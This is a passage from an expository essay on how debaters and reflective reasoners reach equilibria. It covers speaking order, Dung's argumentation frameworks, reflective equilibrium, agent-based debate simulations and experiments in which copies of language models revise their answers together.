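Even when debaters are honest and start with the same prior, the order in which they speak can change the belief they end up sharing. Suppose Alice holds a red, black or blank card, Bob holds a red or black one, and there are five equally likely deals.

| Alice's card | Bob's card | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | yes |
| red | black | no |
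| black | red | no |
| black | black | yes |
| blank | black | no |

Both cards are in fact red. If Alice speaks first, she says 1/2. Bob infers that her card isn't blank, because she would have said 0 if it were. He would now say 1/2 whether his own card was red or black, so Alice learns nothing from him, and they stop at 1/2.

If Bob speaks first, he also says 1/2. With a black card he would have said 1/3, because the blank card was still possible, so Alice knows that his card is red and says 1, and Bob agrees. Alice's opening statement in the first version was informative, but it ruled out the blank card, and she needed that possibility to work out Bob's card from his answer.

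In *Communication, consensus and order*, Houy and Ménager (2008) studied groups whose members value information. They proved that if it is common knowledge that some members disagree about which of two speaking orders to use, both orders lead to the same consensus. Alice and Bob have no such disagreement over the cards, because starting with Bob never leaves either of them worse informed.

Speaking order matters for another reason when people care how they appear to others. *Information aggregation in debate*, by Ottaviani and Sørensen, models a committee whose members speak in turn about a public decision and each want to appear well informed. Some may therefore hold back their own evidence and agree with earlier speakers. A better speaking order can draw out more of what the members know, but not all of it. Having the most senior people speak last is a common way to stop others deferring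 to them, but it isn't always the best order.

### Arguments that attack each other

Real debaters give reasons as well as probabilities. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out which arguments survive a dispute using only the attacks between them. He represented the dispute as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

Suppose Alice argues that her passport will take two weeks because the passport office says so, and that a travel blog with a different estimate is unreliable. Bob argues that it will take two months because that is the blog's estimate, and that the office is unreliable. The two arguments attack each other.

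Dung calls a set of arguments *admissible* if no member attacks another and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks one of its members. An admissible set is a *preferred extension* if no larger admissible set contains it. The office argument and the blog argument attack each other, and neither has any other attacker. Each is therefore admissible by itself, but the two can't belong to the same admissible set, so this dispute has two preferred extensions.

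The *grounded extension* is a more cautious choice. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds any argument the set defends until there is nothing to add. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension. Here it is empty because each argument has an attacker.

*Sceptical acceptance* means accepting only the arguments that belong to every preferred extension, and in this case there are none. *Credulous acceptance* means accepting any argument that belongs to at least one preferred extension. In this case that includes both arguments, although nobody could consistently defend them together.

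Suppose Alice points out that the blog's last post is five years old, and nobody has an answer. Her argument attacks the blog argument and has no attacker, so the grounded extension starts with it and then adds the office argument. These two arguments also form the only preferred extension. The result doesn't depend on who raised which argument first, but it holds only for the arguments raised so far. If Bob replies that the date on the page is a typo, and that reply stands, the office and blog arguments are tied again.

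An extension is not a Nash equilibrium, since the graph contains no payoffs, but there is a close parallel to the judge with circular preferences. If three arguments attack each other in a ring, no set containing any of them is admissible, so the only preferred extension is empty. Dung's method therefore accepts none of the three, while debaters who always move to the winning answer would go round the ring forever.

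### Reflective equilibrium

A person working alone can also revise two sets of beliefs against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry describes the method of that name, which John Rawls set out in 1971, as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements. It starts with *considered judgements*, which people make when they are calm and reasonably well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that account for those judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person may revise either one, and the process ends when they fit.

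In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, the principles have to fit the initial judgements, with only minor corrections. The *wide* version, which Rawls favoured, also includes rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other fields. The initial judgements may then change completely.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes someone who believes that average well-being should be as high as possible. This person hears an argument that eugenics could raise it, and finds the conclusion intuitively wrong. They could ignore the intuition, put the case aside for later, change the principle, or loosen how closely cases must fit it. Reflective equilibrium permits all four, so two people with the same principle and the same intuitions can reach different positions. This resembles the A/B example, where the final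 answer depended on which side gave way first, but here the two sides are a person's own principle and judgement.

In a well-known 2010 objection, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that following the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly is not enough to justify a belief. Someone might begin with the considered judgement that killing at random is morally required, apply the method without a mistake, and still hold that judgement at the end. They also argued that even if everyone reaches an equilibrium individually, people with different starting points may not reach the same one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter agree that people may reach different equilibria, but they reject the explanation that this is due to different starting points. They argue that choices made along the way can separate people who start from the same place, and they tested this with computer simulations.

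Critics want different people to converge because otherwise the method seems to support conflicting moral views, each justified only for the person who holds it. They also want each person to reach the same principles whatever the starting point, since otherwise those principles may depend on which case the person considered first. Rawls conceded that both the initial judgements and the course of reflection might affect the result. There is some evidence for the worry about order in a 2015 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

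*Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* (2017) discusses the charge that reflective equilibrium ends either in relativism or in disguised intuitionism, the view that we can simply see that some moral claims are true. If the method admits any considered judgement, it admits the random killer's too. If we exclude that judgement because it is obviously false, we are relying on a moral insight we had before using the method.

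Coherentists reply that a belief gains support from its fit with everything else a person believes. On this view, a carefully worked-out position can be better justified than a set of half-formed opinions, even if other positions are equally coherent. This seems right, but a coherent defence of random killing would gain support in the same way. The philosophers Baumberger and Brun therefore also require that enough of the final commitments have some credibility of their own. That would give us grounds for rejecting the defence of random killing, provided we can say which commitments are credible. Most defenders of the method don't want to decide this in advance, because they think standards of justification should come out of the reflection itself.

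T. M. Scanlon defends a pluralist reply. He suggests that when two people reach different equilibria, each should look back at where they diverged and ask who made the better choice. We can accept that someone followed the method conscientiously without having to accept their principles. If we find no fault on either side, we may conclude that the positions are equally justified. Scanlon doesn't regard this as relativism, because "equally justified" is as objective a verdict as "better justified". *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) also supports a pluralist view, using a computer model in which the method increased agreement without producing a unique result.

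### What to do about several equilibria

We call an answer *settled* if it is the same in every equilibrium the process could reach from the given start. With the two coins, 1/2 is settled. With the two red cards, the answer is settled only once we know Alice will speak first.

A cautious person could accept only what all the equilibria share, as in sceptical acceptance. Similarly, in Rawls's later idea of an *overlapping consensus*, people with different religions and philosophies each reach their own equilibrium, and all of them support the same political principles for different reasons. But equilibria often share very little, and in the A/B example and the passport dispute they share nothing. Including a single strange equilibrium can also remove almost everything from what is shared. If we include the random killer's, we can no longer accept even that random killing is wrong, and to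 exclude it we need a reason beyond the policy itself.

The conclusions that the equilibria share may also be badly supported. Suppose Alice and Bob want to travel in six months, and someone objects that they can't safely book because they have no figure for passport times. The office argument and the blog argument both attack this objection, since each provides a figure well under six months. Both preferred extensions now include the conclusion that it is safe to book, although the grounded extension is still empty. But according to each argument, the other's source is unreliable. If both are right about that, Alice and Bob have no good evidence that the passport will arrive in time. The philosopher John Horty made a similar objection in 2002. An overlapping consensus is less vulnerable to this objection when its supporters' reasons differ without discrediting one another, and when the purpose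 is to find rules that people can live under together.

Debaters can also use a rule to choose between the equilibria. Payoff dominance and risk dominance did not help find the truth, but a rule can do better if there is a reason to adopt it before anyone knows which answer it favours. "Let Bob speak first" is a good rule for the cards because it leads to the correct answer in all five deals, and "Show each other your coins" is good for the same reason. Scanlon's advice to look for the point of divergence can also work, for example if one person dismissed an intuition only because they were tired.

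In ethics, people are likely to disagree about the rule for revision as well. Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which a person abandons most of them. A rule that keeps people close to their starting points would help keep the random killer committed to killing. A rule that permits radical change might lead him to give up his view, but it might also lead a decent person to adopt it. Anyone choosing between these rules will be tempted to judge them by the views they lead to, which requires already having a view about the moral question the rules were supposed to help answer.

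The remaining option is to conclude that the question has no single answer. This is correct for the couple who only want to travel together. Either destination is right if both choose it, because nothing else in their payoffs could make one better. The existence of two equilibria would not have been enough to show this. Alice and Bob can settle on 1/2 or on 1, but the red cards match either way, and a defendant is guilty or innocent whatever two juries decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moral facts, if there are any, could likewise stay fixed while people's equilibria differ or drift. Showing that a moral question has no single answer would require a separate argument that nothing beyond people's reflective attitudes makes an answer correct. Rawls left this open, and described reflective equilibrium as a kind of psychology that doesn't presuppose objective moral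 truths.

Even a unique equilibrium does not show that the answer is true. In the game with the numbers 1 to 9, Alice and Bob would have had the same conversation if the number had been 3. They would have agreed on 1/3 for a true claim, and pooling their evidence would not have helped, because neither could tell 3 from 1 or 2. Their shared prior could also be wrong. If the person choosing the number secretly always picks 3, every pair of debaters who believe the choice is random will settle on 1/3, whoever speaks first.

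## What simulated debates show

Two honest debaters can agree on something false, and their final positions can depend on the order in which they speak. A few examples can show that these outcomes are possible, but not how often they happen, so researchers have programmed simple debaters and run large numbers of debates between them.

Betz (2013), in *Debate Dynamics*, used simulations to study whether arguing helps people agree and whether it brings them closer to the truth. In his model, a position assigns true or false to every proposition under debate. An argument rules out every position that accepts its premises and rejects its conclusion. Debaters move only when their position is ruled out, and they then take the nearest remaining one, which is the one that changes their minds about the fewest propositions. Alice and Bob, in front of a judge, instead look for positions with a higher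 payoff.

### A debate about three propositions

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether Bali is dry in February, whether flights there are cheap, and whether Bali is a better choice than Alaska. TTF means yes to the first two questions and no to the last. There are eight possible positions, and the true one is FTF, meaning Bali is wet, the flights are cheap, and Alaska is the better choice.

| Argument | Rules out | Alice's position | Bob's position |
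|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | TTF, 2 true beliefs | TTT, 1 true belief |
| Bob: it's dry and cheap, so it's better | TTF | TFF, 1 true belief | TTT, 1 true belief |
| Alice: it's dry and better, so everyone wants to go and it can't be cheap | TTT | TFF, 1 true belief | TFT, 0 true beliefs |
| Bob: it's dry and people still pay a lot, so it must be better | TFF | TFT, 0 true beliefs | TFT, 0 true beliefs |

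The simulations require only that a valid argument not rule out the truth, and all of these arguments meet that requirement. But Alice and Bob now agree completely and are wrong about everything. After Bob's first argument, three positions were equally near to Alice's, and one of them was the truth. If she had changed her mind about the weather instead of the price, she would have been right about everything. When several positions are equally near, the simulation picks one at random, and the three moves in the table had a 1 in 12 chance of going this way.

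A valid objection therefore doesn't always leave a debater with more true beliefs. At the start of a debate, a debater with two true beliefs who has to change position ends up with three only one time in three, and otherwise with one. A debater with one true belief gains slightly on average, and a debater with none always gains. If we place a debater at random and rule out one false position at random, the expected share of true beliefs rises only from 50% to 50.6%.

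If the arguments continue until they have ruled out every position but one, everyone must hold the truth, because no valid argument can rule it out. Four more arguments would be enough here, but Alice and Bob may never make them. Each argument in the table starts from premises the opponent accepts and leads to a conclusion the speaker accepts. Once Alice and Bob hold the same position, such an argument can't change either one's position, so they stay at TFT however long they continue.

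### How much argument agreement takes

In the simplest simulations, the arguments are random. Betz's model measures how far a debate has gone by the debate's *inferential density*, which is (n − log₂ σ)/n, where n is the number of propositions and σ is the number of remaining positions. The density is 0 when no argument has ruled out any position and 1 when one position is left. After the three arguments above, it is 0.23. Twenty propositions allow about a million positions. A density of 0.5 leaves 1,024 of them, and 0.8 leaves 16.

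Agreement in these debates depends on the debaters' initial agreement, the density, and how the remaining positions are arranged. These positions sometimes form separate islands and sometimes stay close together in one region. One test followed pairs of debaters who agreed on more than 80% of the sentences at a density of 0.4. In both kinds of debate, further arguments at first reduced their agreement. With islands, agreement began to recover at a density of about 0.6 and was well above 95% by 0.8. Without islands, it recovered much more slowly and caught up only at about 0.9.

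This is probably because similar debaters tend to be on the same island, which shrinks around them as arguments accumulate. Debaters on different islands presumably find it harder to meet. The comparison used only 78 pairs with islands and 76 without, so the exact densities are uncertain. But it suggests that someone who watched only the middle of such a debate could conclude that arguing makes disagreement worse, even though more of the same arguments would eventually remove it.

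Debaters who choose their arguments can do better than chance. Betz compared four strategies. With *convert*, a debater uses premises the opponent accepts to reach a conclusion the debater accepts, as Alice and Bob did. With *fortify*, the debater already accepts both the premises and the conclusion. *Undercut* is a version of convert, and *attack* a version of fortify, that allows only conclusions the opponent rejects. In Betz's chapter *The Consensual Dynamics of Debates with Core Argumentation* (2013), debaters also have core beliefs that they give up only reluctantly. One strategy tested there targets the core beliefs of as many opponents as possible and builds on the most effective strategy from the earlier chapters.

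More argument doesn't lead to agreement in every model. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) simulates groups whose members may benefit from different decisions. With limited information, they can reach a consensus even though they would disagree if they knew everything. In Betz's model, only one position is true, so complete information has to end the disagreement.

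### When debaters choose how to argue

Betz's debaters follow the strategy he gives them. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* uses a version of his model to ask which strategies debaters would choose for themselves. At the end of a debate, each debater's payoff is

w·v − d,

where v is the number of true beliefs they hold, d is the number of times they changed their mind about a proposition, and w is how much they care about truth. In the debate above, Alice changed her mind twice and ended with no true beliefs, so she gets −2. With w = 4.5, she would have got 9 by refusing to debate and keeping her two true beliefs. If she had moved straight to the truth after Bob's first argument and stayed there, she would have got 12.5.

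A strategy is a rule for choosing premises and conclusions. The premises may all be ones the speaker believes, or all ones the opponent believes. Alternatively, they may include at least one that the speaker rejects, or at least one that the opponent rejects. The same four options apply to the conclusion. This gives sixteen strategies, and the seventeenth is *Exit*, which ends the debate for both sides before it starts. Handfield and colleagues sort the strategies into four groups:

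- *Bold* strategies attack one debater's whole position, by drawing a conclusion that this debater rejects from premises the same debater believes.
- *Conservative* strategies also use only one debater's beliefs, but never force that debater to move.
- *Compromising* strategies combine both debaters' beliefs and can force at least one of them to move. Convert is one of these.
- *Refusenik* strategies, which include Exit, never force anyone to move.

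A bold debater can argue against their own position. When every argument is valid, this is an efficient way to find the truth, because the arguments can refute only false positions. A debater who already holds the truth has no valid argument to make against it.

For debates over three propositions, Handfield and colleagues calculated the exact expected payoffs for every pair of strategies, using the probabilities of moving between states of the debate. A state consists of the positions that remain and the position each debater holds. The truth always remains, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of remaining positions, and two debaters can occupy a set of k positions in k² ways. This gives 2,816 states in total. Four propositions would give about 2.5 million, so for larger debates they ran at least 200,000 simulations for each pair of strategies.

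They then looked for equilibria between ways of arguing, rather than between positions as in the holiday examples. Debaters in this model don't choose their positions, which change in response to arguments. Two debaters can therefore be at equilibrium while their beliefs keep changing.

The results below assume a continuation probability of 0.8, which gives an average of four turns. Ruling out every false position takes seven arguments, so most of these debates end too early to guarantee the truth. The table leaves out equilibria in which the debaters randomise.

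| Weight on truth (w) | Strategies with the highest average payoff | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Both compromise | Both exit; or one exits and the other is conservative |
| 3.5 | One is bold, one compromises | Both exit; or one is bold and the other compromises |
| 4.5 | One is bold, one compromises | Both exit; or one is bold and the other compromises |
| 9.5 | Both are bold | Both exit; or both are bold |

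Mutual refusal is an equilibrium in every row, and w determines whether there is also a better one. When w is 2.5, there isn't, and the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain if both compromised, but each is tempted to leave the changing to the other, because each does better by arguing more conservatively, whatever the other does.

At 4.5, each debater cares enough about truth to argue boldly if the other doesn't. The bold debater attacks their own position, while the other uses arguments that may leave their own position alone, and so learns from the debate with fewer changes of mind. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers who both want the road cleared but would each rather let the other shovel. Having one bold debater gives the highest average payoff in the table, but partly because each change of mind lowers the payoff. If both were bold, their beliefs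 would end up somewhat more accurate.

At 9.5, both sides are willing to be bold, and this is an equilibrium. They can still be stuck at mutual refusal, where each expects 14.25. We can't tell from the payoffs alone which will happen.

### Why caring more about truth can lower accuracy

Handfield and colleagues discarded dominated strategies, then reported the accuracy of the equilibrium that their "epistemic planner" would choose. This is the best accuracy that debaters could achieve at equilibrium if something solved the selection problem for them. The researchers also checked the equilibrium with the highest payoffs and found broadly similar accuracy.

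Even with the planner's help, accuracy doesn't always rise with w. Debaters refuse to argue at some values of w, and one of them argues boldly at others. In a narrow range between these, no pair of fixed strategies is an equilibrium once dominated strategies are removed. The debaters have to randomise, as in the ring of three holidays, and within this range a stronger concern for truth can make both of them less accurate.

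A smaller game with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Alice can probe Bob's views or rest, and Bob can be open or guarded. Alice loses 1 point by probing but gains w points if Bob is open, because only then does she learn anything. Bob loses 1 point by being guarded. If he is open, he loses 2 points when Alice probes and none when she rests. If Alice always probes, Bob becomes guarded. Alice then prefers to rest, so Bob prefers to be open, and Alice starts probing again.

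At the mixed equilibrium, Bob is open with probability 1/w, where w is how much Alice cares about the truth, because this makes Alice indifferent between probing and not probing. Alice probes half the time, which makes Bob indifferent too. If w rises from 2 to 4, Bob is open a quarter of the time instead of half, and the chance that Alice learns something falls from 1/4 to 1/8.

This effect depends on the debaters being at a mixed equilibrium, which is a strong assumption. Real debaters who start to care more about truth might probe more, at least for a while. The effect also appears only in a limited range, so it is best read as a warning that better motives don't guarantee better debates.

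The results also change if debaters make mistakes. Handfield and colleagues added a parameter that lets some invalid arguments through. An invalid argument can rule out the truth, and then nobody can return to it. Boldness becomes riskier, because bold debaters keep arguing until one position is left, and each further argument could rule out the truth. In long debates, less argumentative strategies can then be more accurate, because they often reach a stalemate first. With substantial error rates, debaters refuse to argue over a much wider range of w.

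### Reflective equilibrium as a debate with oneself

Beisbart, Betz and Brun built a related model for a single person who adjusts principles and judgements to fit each other. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), the person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles meant to account for them. A score between 0 and 1 combines three things:

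- *account*, or how closely the theory's implications match the commitments;
- *systematicity*, which is higher when a theory has few principles and many implications;
- *faithfulness*, which falls when the person drops or reverses an initial commitment.

The person chooses the theory that scores highest with their current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. This is best-response dynamics with the theory and the commitments as the two players and their shared score as a potential function. There are finitely many combinations, so the process must stop, but it may stop at an equilibrium that isn't the best one.

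One example has two rival principles, X and Y, and five judgements. X implies judgements 1, 2 and 3 and contradicts 4. Y implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 2. At the start, the person accepts all five judgements and has no view on X or Y. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

1. The person adopts a theory with two principles, Y and judgement 1. It fits every judgement except 2, and the score is 0.970.
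2. They reverse judgement 2, accept Y and reject X. The score rises to 0.987.
3. They remove judgement 1 from the theory, because Y alone is simpler. The score rises to 0.991.
4. No principle now accounts for judgement 1, so they stop accepting it. The score rises to 0.992, and the process ends.

At the first step, a theory consisting of X and judgement 5 would have scored the same. The model breaks such ties at random. If it picks this theory, the person ends up accepting X and judgements 1, 2 and 3, and rejecting Y and judgement 4. The two possible end points have only judgement 3 in common, and they contradict each other on both principles and on judgements 2 and 4. The same person, with the same commitments and standards, can therefore reach either end point depending on one random choice between equally good theories.

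Beisbart and colleagues tested the process more generally by running it from 500 random sets of initial commitments, using the same weights. It ended at the highest possible score in 95% of runs. In another 500 runs, they kept to four sets of commitments and varied the weights at random, and it ended at the highest score in 88%. The remaining runs stopped at combinations of theory and commitments that could be improved only by changing both at once.

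### How often the end points differ

The computer study behind the pluralist view in the previous section used this model on a larger scale. It covered 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences, each with two random sets of initial commitments. When a tie created branches, the study followed all of them. It counted only end points that had the highest possible score and a theory that implied exactly the person's commitments. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 could lead to at least one such end point. Of these, 77% could lead to only one, and the rest could lead to several.

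Different starting points usually led to different end points. In 27% of the 2,444 pairs where each start led to exactly one end point, both led to the same one. By a looser test, the share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% before the process to 31% after it. In a separate set of simulations that tried every possible start for 30 sets of arguments, a median of 870 starting points led to only 22 different sets of commitments. So reflection removes most possible views, but every sentence was still accepted at some end points and rejected at others.

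The 23% is not an estimate of how often real people could reach several equilibria, because the arguments were random and the weights came from a search for values that made this kind of end point common. Ties are also the only source of branching in this model, and they depend on treating all commitments as equally firm. The two tied theories differ only in that the one with Y contradicts judgement 2 and the one with X contradicts judgement 4. If the person were slightly surer of one of these judgements than the other, a version of the model that took this into account could break the tie. The end point would then depend on a tiny difference in confidence instead of on chance, which is hardly more reassuring.

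The outcome also depends on the weights. If faithfulness counted for 0.12 in that example and systematicity for 0.53, the person would keep judgement 1 at the last step, even though their theory didn't account for it. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) examines the original model and three variants under a wide range of weights and starting points, and advises choosing among the models according to the context. The result of reflective equilibrium therefore depends partly on a choice made before the simulation begins.

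Baumgaertner and Lassiter changed a more basic feature of the model with X and Y, in which a person can see every sentence and implication at once. In their model, people begin with a rule and meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. A person whose intuition about a case conflicts with the rule has the same four options as in the eugenics example. Each person is certain to reach an equilibrium, but groups rarely converged on a small number of them. People could diverge even when they shared intuitions, starting rules and ways of handling conflicts.

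Baumgaertner and Lassiter deliberately made assumptions that favour convergence, so that a failure would be informative. If the simulated people can't agree even then, real people who follow the same method alone probably won't either. This is a better use of a simulation than estimating a percentage, because the model doesn't have to be realistic in every detail. But the inference assumes that the missing details would make agreement harder, and one of them may make it easier. The simulated people never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that when real communities do reach a shared equilibrium, conversation is probably part of the reason.

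## Experiments with language models that revise their answers together

In the simulations above, a programmer wrote the rule by which each debater changes position. Language models can argue in ordinary words and have no such rule written for them, so researchers have to run the debates to see how the answers change.

Most of these experiments use a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Several language models, often copies of one model, first answer a question separately. In each later round, every model receives the question and all the models' last responses, including its own, and then answers again. They all revise at the same time, and there is no judge. After a few rounds, the group's answer is usually the one that most of the models give.

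Suppose three copies of a language model all answer B, read one another's reasoning, and answer B again. B is then a *fixed point* of the procedure, because feeding these answers in produces the same answers. It need not be a Nash equilibrium, which is defined by payoffs, because the procedure runs without any. We could invent payoffs, for instance by giving each copy 1 point for whatever answer it was already going to give, but then every pattern of answers would count as equilibrium play, including endless swapping. Payoffs are informative only if a simple payoff function accounts for many different moves, as the penalty on squared distances does in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

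Even the fixed point may be only approximate, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of changing its answer in each round, the chance of at least one change over eleven rounds is 28%.

### Three copies of one model

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure on 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and risky requests, 1,700 of which have a reference answer. Each group consisted of three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. These models are small, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

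A model may change its answer just because someone asks again. Therefore, in a control condition called *reflection*, the copies answered the same questions for the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses. The main runs had three rounds of revision, and 600 of the questions had twelve.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy from the opening majority vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
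| Extra unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| 2–1 splits that became unanimous: share ending on the opening majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |
| Initially divided groups that were unanimous after twelve rounds | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| The same after twelve rounds of reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

Debate improved accuracy very little, and Llama's gain is too small to distinguish from zero. These results cover only questions on which a program could read every answer. Including the rest raises the gain to about three points, mostly because unreadable opening answers count against the vote. Debate increased shared errors more clearly. With Llama, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer to 19.2% of questions after debate, compared with 11.8% after reflection.

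The majority could often win even if neither numbers nor better arguments persuaded the third copy. Suppose there are only two possible answers and, in each round, every copy adopts the current answer of one of the three copies, picked at random. A 2–1 split then becomes unanimous within three rounds 70% of the time, and 73% of those unanimous groups end on the opening majority's answer. Llama's figure is also 73%, and the uncertainty range for Qwen's, 69% to 83%, includes 73%. Only Gemma's majority clearly did better than random copying would predict.

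When most models in a group started with the same wrong answer, every model ended up agreeing on it 76% of the time, in both Qwen and Llama groups. With reflection, this fell to 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

In the twelve-round runs, most groups did not change their answers after the first turn (90% of Qwen groups, 70% of Llama groups and 88% of Gemma groups). The answers had reached something like a fixed point, but the arguments for them kept changing. Between turns 1 and 11, the average response grew by 224 characters for Qwen and 573 for Llama. Huang and Caragea (2025) found a similar early stop in *MADIAVE*, where older models inferred product attributes from pictures and text. Scores rose in the first round or two and then only fluctuated, and the models often agreed on a wrong answer.

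To measure how much three agreeing copies are worth as evidence, Batra and colleagues estimated the correlation ρ between their correctness on the same question. Three copies then count as

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This is 3 if their errors are unrelated, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies disagreed at the start, twelve rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model. Reflection left between 1.70 and 2.10. A low number isn't bad in itself, since three copies that always found the truth together would also count as one voter. Here, however, groups that started out divided ended in unanimous error on 40% to 57% of the questions with a reference answer, compared with 9% to 21% after reflection. Those shares come from only about 45 groups and are very uncertain.

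### What changes a model's answer

Batra and colleagues also investigated why copies switch. They took cases in which a copy changed its answer after reading the others, and reran them so that the copy had to answer before writing any new reasoning. Qwen already gave its new answer in 65% of these cases, Llama in 52% and Gemma in 49%. For changes during reflection, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%. Much of the reasoning that a copy writes after reading its peers therefore supports a choice it would have made without that reasoning.

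The reasoning that a copy *reads* matters more. For Qwen, seeing only a peer's answer multiplied the odds that a copy would give that answer rather than its own by about 1.8. Seeing only the peer's reasoning, with the final answer removed, multiplied them by about 3.7. The reasoning may have persuaded the copy by being long or confident, or by making the answer obvious, so this result doesn't show that the reasoning was good.

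Labels had a large effect too. Presenting a peer's response, unchanged, as the copy's own earlier response multiplied the odds of the answer in it by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the response to another place in the prompt made almost no difference. Describing the peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record multiplied the odds by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 respectively. Calling the peer a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public had a smaller effect in all three models, and almost none in Llama.

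So two debates can start from identical answers and arguments and still follow different revision rules, because the arguments are labelled differently. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, changed the rule more directly by telling three different models how they felt about one another. They told some groups that the models trusted or liked each other, or were open to each other's proposals, and told other groups the opposite. On opinion questions, the friendly descriptions turned more opening disagreements into consensus than the hostile ones did. On factual questions, the friendly descriptions usually made the final majority less accurate than giving no description, and in some conditions consensus became more common but less often correct.

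The models saw the descriptions before giving their first answers, so the descriptions may have changed the starting points as well as the revisions. Even telling the models that their relations were neutral produced different results from saying nothing about them. There may be no neutral version of this procedure whose end points we could treat as natural.

### Models that argue without moving

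Groups of models don't always move towards agreement. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) used 50 survey questions about political and social issues, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Groups of two or three models answered separately, then replied to one another for four or five turns. Some groups consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of three different GPT-5.6 models, and some of Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from different developers. Before each reply, the model received an instruction to look for common ground or to test the other's position hard, or no instruction about tone.

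Models told to be friendly reported strong agreement with each other's arguments in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% for models told to be hostile. But the instructions hardly changed the models' answers. Qian found that a model's first and last answers were the same option in 92% to 97% of cases, depending on the group.

In Batra's experiment, by contrast, nearly all divided groups ended up unanimous. Qian's figure includes questions on which the models agreed from the start, which leave little room for change. The models and the task also differ. Batra's copies answered the question again after seeing every response, whereas Qian's models replied to one argument and reported their own position alongside the reply. Subject matter probably doesn't explain the difference, since Batra and colleagues found that unanimity among Qwen copies increased most on moral trade-offs and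 public policy.

Once Qian's models had given an answer, they seem to have become unlikely to change it. Given only the question, Qwen3.8-27B assigned an average probability of 46% to the option it went on to choose, and 93% once its own answer was in the text. For Inkling, the average rose from 78% to 99%. When an opening answer has a probability of only 46%, a second run could easily open with a different one, which the debate would probably not change either. With models like these, most of the variation in where debates end may arise before any arguments are exchanged.

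Criticism made Qwen3.8-27B endorse its original wording less fully, though the model still chose the same option. Qian asked it to rate its earlier statement from 1 to 7 after either a peer's reply or neutral filler of about the same length. In exchanges where both sides leaned towards disagreement, the average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the reply. Inkling's ratings barely changed.

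When models did give up an answer, they had usually conceded the point first. If a peer leaned towards disagreement and the model then reported strong agreement with that criticism, it switched options in all 35 cases in groups of GPT-5.6 models and in 11 of 20 in the mixed groups. One model changed its answer after a peer pointed out the ordinary reading of the question, which it had missed. Qian suggests giving debaters different information or tools so that they have more to learn from each other. This is plausible and agrees with the theory of honest debaters who exchange evidence, but the experiment didn't test it.

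### Where a hidden belief would bring positions to rest

Final answers show that a group has stopped, but they don't show whether it would have stopped there from a different start. A fitted revision rule can make a prediction about this. In the rule that Pokharel and Dantu fitted to their diagnosis debates, a copy whose current probability is x, whose neighbour's is y and whose hidden belief is b moves to

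x + α(y − x) + β(b − x).

Here α is the strength of the pull towards the neighbour and β the strength of the pull towards the hidden belief. The copy stops moving when the two pulls cancel, at

x = (αy + βb) / (α + β).

This is the best response from the passport discussion, with the hidden belief in place of the evidence and w = α/(α + β). As in that discussion, the opening positions don't affect the resting point unless β is zero, in which case every shared position is a resting point.

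The average estimate of β was between 0.34 and 0.36 for all three models. With β = 0.34, raising all three opening probabilities by 0.2 without changing the hidden beliefs would leave the probabilities only 0.025 higher after five rounds, because each round removes 34% of the remaining difference.

However, the evidence for this account is weak. Each run has only five revisions, and the uncertainty range for an individual copy's β included zero in 46% of cases for Llama, 73% for Qwen and 87% for gpt-oss-20b. The data are therefore often insufficient to distinguish a debate with one resting point from a debate with a range of them.

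Predictions for runs left out of the fitting are a better test. The hidden-belief rule predicted these runs best for eight of the ten diseases with Llama, seven with Qwen and two with gpt-oss. But with Qwen it explained an average of only 8% of the variation in the changes, slightly less than the 10% for simple averaging. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss copies are anchored to their own first answers, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If so, changing a gpt-oss copy's first answer would change where the debate ends, though this may not be true of other models.

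They also report that the final positions lay within the range of the estimated hidden beliefs in 74% of runs for Llama and Qwen and 60% for gpt-oss. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they estimated those beliefs from the same runs.

### Two theorems about accuracy

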